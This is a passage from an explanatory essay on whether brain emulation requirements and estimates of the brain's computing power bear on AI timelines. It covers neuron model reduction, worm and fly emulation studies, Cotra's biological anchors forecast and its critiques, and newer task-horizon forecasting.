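Biology seems to have some separations of this kind. Beniaguev points out that nearly all neurons communicate through spikes, a common interface between very different cells. At an ordinary synapse, the receiving neuron responds to the spike's arrival, whatever chemistry inside the sender produced it. He suggests that evolution may favour such interfaces because they let one component change without forcing changes in all the others, though he presents this as a loosely grounded intuition.

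A program can replace everything behind such an interface if it produces the same spikes. But the interface is incomplete, because neuropeptides spread outside synapses and a synapse's past calcium levels affect how it responds later. Chirimuuta's argument is strongest for these processes. A program could still represent them as numbers, but researchers would have to learn how many it needs.

### Noise and redundancy

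Defenders of simpler models can reply that the brain is noisy, as Sandberg and Bostrom did about chaos. A synapse may release its neurotransmitter in response to one spike but not the next, so other neurons could hardly rely on details that have smaller effects than this variation.

Neurons that differ in their cellular details can also behave alike. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025) describes how neurons with different mixtures of ion channels can have similar activity because the mixtures have similar effects at each timescale. *Model reduction as interpretability* reports that seven neuron models with very different dendrites and channels performed qualitatively the same computation.

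Similar evidence comes from the visual system. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes a network with 60 million parameters that predicts how neurons in a monkey's visual area V4 respond to images. Researchers compressed it into models with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer, that were comparably accurate.

These results cover limited conditions. The seven neuron models matched in one situation, and the visual networks predict responses to images, not to every possible pattern of spikes. An emulated person would have to sleep, get hungry, learn and react to drugs. Two models that agree in a laboratory test might differ under some of these conditions.

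An emulation may need to keep some mechanisms because they help neurons tolerate noise. *Active dendrites* describes a simulation in which three NMDA spikes were triggered 50 milliseconds apart in different parts of a neuron's dendrites. NMDA spikes last much longer than ordinary spikes, so they still added up and made the cell fire. A neuron that works this way can tolerate large variations in when its inputs arrive, but a simplified model without active dendrites might not.

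The argument from noise also works better for random errors than for systematic ones. Random errors partly cancel out across many neurons. But if a model leaves out a chemical that makes every neuron in a region slightly more excitable, the errors all go in the same direction. Noise and redundancy are good reasons to think that an emulation can skip individual molecules, but modellers can't use them to decide which larger mechanisms are safe to remove.

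### What worms and flies show

Small animals provide a better test, because computing power is hardly a constraint. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the worm's wiring, running in simulated bodies, now reproduce specific behaviours, but they say researchers have yet to demonstrate validated emulations of small animals.

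One reason is that the map omits important signals. In 2023 researchers at Princeton University used light to activate individual neurons in worms' heads and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals did not match their predictions from anatomy, and experiments with mutant worms showed that chemicals travelling outside the synapses accounted for part of the difference. This is direct evidence that connections alone are not enough to predict how signals travel, even in a very small nervous system.

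Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu, a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, and his colleagues published a model of the fly's central brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and set the strength of each connection from the wiring diagram. They made each connection excitatory or inhibitory based on the chemical that the sending neuron probably releases. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it accurately predicted which other neurons respond to taste and help start feeding. The team confirmed some of its predictions by activating neurons in live flies.

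A model with real wiring can therefore achieve a lot with point neurons. But feeding and grooming responses depend on fairly direct paths from the senses to the muscles. The model gave all its neurons the same basic electrical properties, had no spontaneous activity, and left out neuropeptides and direct electrical connections. It is less convincing evidence that point neurons can capture longer-lasting states such as hunger, in which neuropeptides have a large role.

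Another 2024 study shows that researchers can sometimes fill in missing properties without measuring them. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They kept the known wiring and trained the network to detect motion by adjusting the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This method works only when researchers already know what a circuit does, which they don't for most circuits in a human brain.

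### Why missing data is the main barrier

Zanichelli and colleagues call the lack of data a "more fundamental limitation" than the hardware bottlenecks. Researchers need data on the brain's wiring and the properties of its cells and synapses to build an emulation, and recordings of the brain's activity to check it. Nobody has all of these data for any mammal.

The cost of reconstructing each neuron in a wiring map has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion. Large mammalian neurons also take more work, because people have to check and correct the computer's tracing of their long, complicated branches. The images of even a small mammal's brain could fill exabytes (millions of terabytes) of storage.

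Even a complete map of the brain's connections would leave out much of what a model needs. Electron microscopy shows where neurons touch but reveals little about their receptors and ion channels, which affect how strong a synapse is and how easily a cell fires. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see synapses, can also label many molecules, but nobody has yet used it to map every connection in a mammal's brain. Both methods require dead tissue, so the map wouldn't record brain activity.

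Recording activity is harder still. Researchers can now follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex by imaging calcium, though this doesn't reveal each spike. Imaging voltage does reveal each spike, but only for tens of thousands of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Very few datasets combine a wiring map with recordings from the same individual.

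Neurons with different ion channels can behave alike. This helps someone who only wants a working model, but it makes a particular neuron's properties hard to infer from its activity, so more recordings may not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend experiments that switch selected neurons on or off and measure the effects. Models that predict the same normal brain activity may predict different responses to such a change.

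Even well-studied neurons lack reliable general-purpose models. In *How to train your neuron*, Tar, Sáray and colleagues (2026) built a detailed model of a hippocampal pyramidal neuron, one of the most studied types in the brain. They note that most models are designed to explain a particular phenomenon, and that the general models needed to predict behaviour under natural conditions are still rare.

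Hardware estimates will remain uncertain until researchers know which details matter. A spiking model with 100 trillion synapses fits on existing clusters, while a model that includes each cell's full chemistry is far beyond what they can run. Zanichelli and colleagues call the necessary level of detail a "central, unresolved question". They suggest answering it in worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies by collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individuals. Researchers could then remove one mechanism at a time from a successful model and see when its predictions fail. The results would narrow the range of estimates for the human brain but might not settle the question, because human cortical neurons have larger and more complex dendrites than even rat neurons do.

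## How have AI forecasts used estimates of the brain's computing power?

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to judge how large an AI model must be and how much computation it would take to train one. In the best-known forecast of this kind, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated an even chance of world-changing AI by about 2050. Many forecasters now think that date is too late. Cotra erred mainly by expecting training methods to improve more slowly than they did, and her estimate for the brain mattered much less. Newer forecasts mostly start from what AI systems can already do.

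### From a brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asks when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimates the computation needed for this training from several biological quantities, which she calls anchors.

She starts with Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and multiplies it by ten because human-made things tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Her model therefore needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second.

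The next step is the number of parameters. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. Cotra assumes 0.1 to 10 of these passes a second, a range that covers the firing rate of synapses, the speed of speech and human reaction times. She settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives

10¹⁶ ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

This falls within the usual range of estimates for the brain's synapses.

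She then works out the training computation as

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α,

where *F* is the FLOP per subjective second and *P* the number of parameters. *K* × *P*^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. Cotra takes α to be about 0.8, based on experience with existing networks.

*H* is the "effective horizon length", the amount of activity needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, this is about a second. For a model that learns to run companies, it could be years. Cotra calls *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and uses three ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and one year.

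The genome anchor uses the same formula with a horizon of years but only 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. The idea is that evolution produced large brains by selecting among compact genomes, and that AI researchers might find a similar shortcut. Cotra doubts they could find one soon.

Her last two anchors don't depend on the size of the model. One is the computation a single brain performs while a person grows up. The other is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, most of which belonged to tiny animals such as nematode worms. She assumes 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP/s, for 10¹⁶ seconds, which comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP instead, which is a small change compared with the gaps between the anchors.

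| Anchor | Taken from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | the brain's FLOP/s | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | the brain's FLOP/s and the size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | the brain's FLOP/s | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | the brain's FLOP/s | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

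The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. All the figures assume the algorithms of 2020.

Cotra also lowered the probability she gave to very low estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP, which cost around $1 million. If a little more computation had been enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would already have built it. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and barely affected most of the other anchors.

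### From computation to a date

Cotra estimated a date by comparing the cost of the training run with what somebody might spend on it. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, she assumed that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years, up to a limit. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output.

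The medium-horizon anchor shows how these trends combine. Scott Alexander's 2022 explainer, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, gives a 2020 price of about $1 for 10¹⁷ FLOP and a budget of $1 billion in 2025. For this anchor, Cotra let algorithms improve by a factor of two every two years, up to about a thousandfold. A simplified version of her calculation gives:

| Year | Cost of the training run | Available budget |
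|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $300 quadrillion | about $1 million |
| 2040 | $1.2 trillion | $180 billion |
| 2050 | $73 billion | about $500 billion |

By this anchor, the run becomes affordable in the 2040s. Cotra repeated the calculation for every anchor, with a wide range of values for each, then weighted and combined the results. She got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra (2022) says in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that these results had been close to her overall view at the time.

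### A lifetime of brain activity

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with real training runs. Cotra assumes that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. In that time the brain performs

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

AI companies have trained models with far more computation than the lifetime figure. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*. Outside estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, are about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the lifetime figure.

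Cotra did not expect 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough, because AI systems learn less efficiently than people. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and AlphaStar trained for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with useful assumptions from evolution, such as what a face looks like. She therefore raised her median estimate a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, and then to 10²⁸ after giving less weight to low estimates. Training Grok 4 took about a twentieth of that computation.

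However, xAI had better algorithms than those of 2020. If algorithms improved threefold a year, which is roughly what later measurements suggest, a FLOP in 2025 achieved as much as about 240 FLOP in 2020. Grok 4's run would then count as about 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times the anchor's median of 10²⁸. AI has not yet changed the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so that median was probably too low. Cotra herself gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

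### Where the trillion parts would enter

In this forecast, the argument about a trillion parts would be a reason to raise the first step's estimate of the brain's computation, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But that estimate already accounts for the brain's scale, because Carlsmith's calculation starts from at least 100 trillion synapses. Including rewiring would add very little computation. To raise the figure much, a sceptic would have to show that AI must reproduce more of the brain's biological detail.

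Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation estimates give an idea of how far the figure could rise: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a spiking network and 10²² for electrophysiology. Suppose that training computation rises in proportion, and that the largest training runs grow fivefold each year. The delay is then the number of years it takes to make up the difference:

- for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, log 1,000 ÷ log 5 ≈ 4 years
- for 10²² FLOP/s, log 10,000,000 ÷ log 5 ≈ 10 years.

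Even if the estimate of the brain's computing power were ten million times too low, AI would arrive only a decade later, as long as growth continued at the same rate.

Training computation may rise faster than FLOP per second, though. The two rise in proportion under Cotra's lifetime anchor, but under her neural network anchors a larger model also needs more data. She estimates that ten times as many FLOP per second means about a hundred times as much training computation. The delays would then be about 9 and 20 years. If AI can do the brain's tasks without emulating it, however, these higher figures cause no delay.

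Fivefold annual growth may not last either. Epoch AI calculates that a US project on the scale of the Apollo programme, at $244 billion a year for three years, could support a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 240 times Grok 4's, and companies would reach it in less than four years if fivefold growth continued. Budgets could hardly keep multiplying after that, so further growth would have to come from cheaper computation and better algorithms. At the rate Cotra assumed, falling prices alone would take 25 years to increase computation a thousandfold.

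The second problem is more serious for anyone who expects AI soon. A large error in the estimate for the brain would matter little while computing power was growing fast, but it could add decades to a forecast if AI required more computing power than companies or governments can pay for.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but that nobody would forecast AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Alexander illustrates the point with an imagined Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that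 people will build spaceships once they can build ships as big as the Moon.

Yudkowsky also denied that better algorithms merely save a certain amount of computation. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page on the debate, reproduces one of his challenges, which was to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of DeepMind's AlphaGo but only the technology of 2006. At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, a decade of better algorithms would reduce the computation needed by roughly that factor. In 2006 researchers were only starting to publish practical ways to train networks with many layers, so a computer 16 times as powerful would not have helped them much.

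Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy at the time, defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the estimates useful as bounds. Training one gigantic model is a brute-force way to build AI. If it would work by a certain date, a cleverer method could only bring that date forward, which is why Epoch AI describes the date when brute force would succeed as a "soft upper bound".

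This is a reasonable answer to the objection that AI need not resemble a brain, but it depends on brute force working at the scale Cotra estimates. The comparison with the brain can't establish that, because a network with as much computing power as a brain might still lack something else the brain has.

The commenter David Schneider-Joseph later found a more specific weakness, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra based her adjustment for AI's inefficiency largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which have almost nothing to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020. A forecaster in 2000 could have used the same comparisons to get about the same computing requirement for the algorithms of 2000. Yet twenty years of progress should have lowered the requirement by a factor of a few hundred at Cotra's rate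 of improvement, or by a factor of more than a billion if algorithms improved threefold a year.

Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and his objection doesn't support the view that the brain's complexity makes AI distant. If we can't infer how much computation AI needs from how much the brain uses, a larger estimate for the brain is no reason to expect AI later.

### What went wrong with the forecast

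Alexander reviewed the forecast again in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He credits Cotra with recognising that more computation would keep improving AI. She was also nearly right about how quickly companies would raise their spending and how quickly the price of computation would fall.

Cotra's largest mistake was her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test with a clear score than on a broad set of abilities. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the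 model.

According to Alexander, later research found that algorithmic progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. He compares Cotra's assumptions with figures from Epoch AI, which John Crox collected in a 2025 report card on a later version of the model:

| Growth each year | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's figures |
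|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computation | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Effective computation is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Over ten years, it would increase by a factor of about 370,000 at the forecast rate and about 20 billion at the measured rate. If the computation needed for training still rises in proportion to the brain estimate, the measured rate would shorten the delay from 4 years to about 3 for an estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and from 10 years to about 7 for 10²² FLOP/s.

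Crox checked a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, which Open Philanthropy published. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox entered Epoch AI's growth rates, the date moved to 2030. Alexander notes that 2030 fits current expectations, but this is only agreement between forecasts, because nobody can yet check the date against what happened.

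Earlier tests of the model had not shown how much the rate of algorithmic progress mattered. In 2022 Alexander changed the weights of the anchors, cut the maximum budget, slowed economic growth and altered the rates of progress, but the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He had tried a rate at which better algorithms halve the computing power needed every 18 months, whereas threefold progress each year halves it in less than eight. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the model, though complicated, depended on one or two inputs, and had named algorithmic progress as a doubtful one.

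Alexander also defends the anchors, saying that the extreme ones roughly cancel out and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the result. In response to Yudkowsky's objection, he says that no new paradigm has replaced the scaling of neural networks, but that Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably come before the 2050s.

A rebuttal appeared online on 15 February 2026. Its author accepts that averaging several estimates can reduce random errors, but only if the estimates came from a sound process. The author sees an anchor made up almost entirely of nematodes as a sign that the process was no longer connected to the problem, and argues that if the estimates at both ends are absurd, their cancelling out gives no reason to trust the ones in the middle.

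The rebuttal also argues that there was a new paradigm. Since 2024, companies have improved their models by letting them compute for longer before they answer. Earlier generations of GPT had increased training computation about a hundredfold, while GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. The author thinks the longer computation before answering is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Some readers replied that it soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

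The rebuttal is right about the averaging, because Cotra's anchors range over thirteen orders of magnitude and their average is only as good as the reasons for including each one. But the measured growth rates are still enough to explain most of the error in the date. Computing for longer when answering may or may not be a new paradigm, depending partly on the definition, but it allowed AI to do harder tasks without a matching increase in training computation. A forecast based only on training computation would miss this.

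### What forecasts rest on now

Many forecasters now extrapolate from the tasks AI systems can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026 METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. By May it had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

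To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is enough. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team, a group of AI forecasters, guesses that AI could start to seriously improve itself at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. At the 89-day rate, going from 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours would take about ten months. But a model that succeeds half the time on METR's tasks may do much worse in a real job, where instructions are vaguer and mistakes do more harm. Alexander warns that the horizon needed on METR's tasks could be very different.

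METR's horizon also differs from Cotra's. Hers is the amount of activity needed to give a model useful feedback during training, while METR's is the length of task a trained model can do. Alexander treats them as comparable and concludes that METR's results rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds. That doesn't follow, because a model trained with a short horizon may still be able to do long tasks. Language models learn much of what they know by predicting the next fragment of text, which has a very short training horizon, and they now complete tasks that take people hours. This is some evidence for the short-horizon anchor, although companies also train models on longer tasks.

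Forecasters also look at how much AI speeds up AI research, since faster research would bring later advances forward. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra discusses a METR trial in which software developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. She didn't expect that to remain true. More recently, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outside checks would be more convincing.

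Revenue is a third source of evidence. It shows how much customers will pay for AI's work, and it helps fund larger training runs. In 2020, Cotra argued that AI would already be earning much more if a transformative model were easy to build. Revenue is an imperfect guide to ability, because companies can take years to reorganise their work around a useful tool.

None of these methods needs a figure for the brain. Some forecasters still use Cotra's framework with their own estimate of the computation required. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecast *AI 2027*, commented on Cotra's post *Draft report on AI timelines* that her report was the best thing anyone had written on the subject. He compared it to a climate model and thought everyone should start from it, though he wanted a lower estimate of the computation AI needs. Forecasters now use the brain mainly as a rough check on whether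 such an estimate is plausible.

### Why forecasters still disagree

Forecasters who expect AI soon point to fast growth in effective computation and in the length of tasks AI can complete. Many also expect a feedback loop, in which AI helps design better AI and eventually builds the chips and robots it runs on. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra says that by the early 2030s AI will probably surpass the best human experts at every task they can do remotely. In 2022, she had already moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040.

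Some of the disagreement is about how AI would affect economic growth. People who expect rapid change note that growth has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years, as larger populations produced more ideas and those ideas supported larger populations. They see no reason for growth to stay near 2% a year if AI and robots could do all the work of making more AI and robots.

People who expect slower change reply that growth in the richest economies has stayed near 2% for more than a century, even as electricity, television and computers spread. Some people predicted that each of these technologies would cause a sudden acceleration, but none appeared in the statistics. Plans also tend to meet unforeseen obstacles. Even a very capable AI might have to wait for experiments, factories, permits or customers.

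People who expect slower progress also argue that if AI depends on training runs that grow severalfold each year, progress could slow when budgets stop growing. Alexander says that most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that people who forecast later dates tend to doubt that the present approach will succeed at all. Both doubts are about the limits of today's methods and don't depend on how many neurons and connections the brain has.

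Some disagreements disappear when people define their terms. Cotra describes a panel on which about seven of ten speakers expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can do, yet eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she asked about the conflict, several said they had meant something much weaker by human-level AI. Forecasts for a useful general assistant and for a machine that can replace any worker can therefore differ by decades, even if the forecasters agree about the technology.

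### A trillion parameters and 100 trillion synapses

Some AI models now have about as many parameters as the argument's figure for the number of parts in the brain. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 1% of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, and a three-hundredth of the number of parameters Cotra expected a transformative model to need.

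Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each word fragment it processes. At two FLOP per parameter and ten fragments a second, a fast human reading speed, it needs about

32 billion × 2 × 10 = 6.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

This is around 1,600 times less than Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵. Longer reasoning and longer documents take more computation, but they would have to increase it by about that factor to close the gap.

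Unlike synapses, a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and a program can use each one far more often than the brain uses a synapse. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of synapses is therefore a poor way to measure how close AI is to the brain. It is still good evidence that a machine can do some skilled work without as many adjustable parts as the brain, because models with far fewer can write working software, and some complete programming tasks that take skilled people many hours.

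However, Kimi K2 learned from far more text than a child needs to learn a language. Moonshot trained it on about 15.5 trillion word fragments, or some 5,000 lifetimes of reading by Cotra's conversion for GPT-3. Researchers also still dispute how well AI can manage projects that last for months, work reliably without supervision, or handle unfamiliar physical tasks.

These remaining abilities may depend on the brain's much larger number of connections, since a larger network may be able to learn more from each example. But AI systems have already gained many other abilities that people once thought would require a machine much more like a brain. Evidence that the remaining ones depend on size would have to show that they improve only as networks approach the brain's size, and that better algorithms or training data can't produce them in smaller networks.
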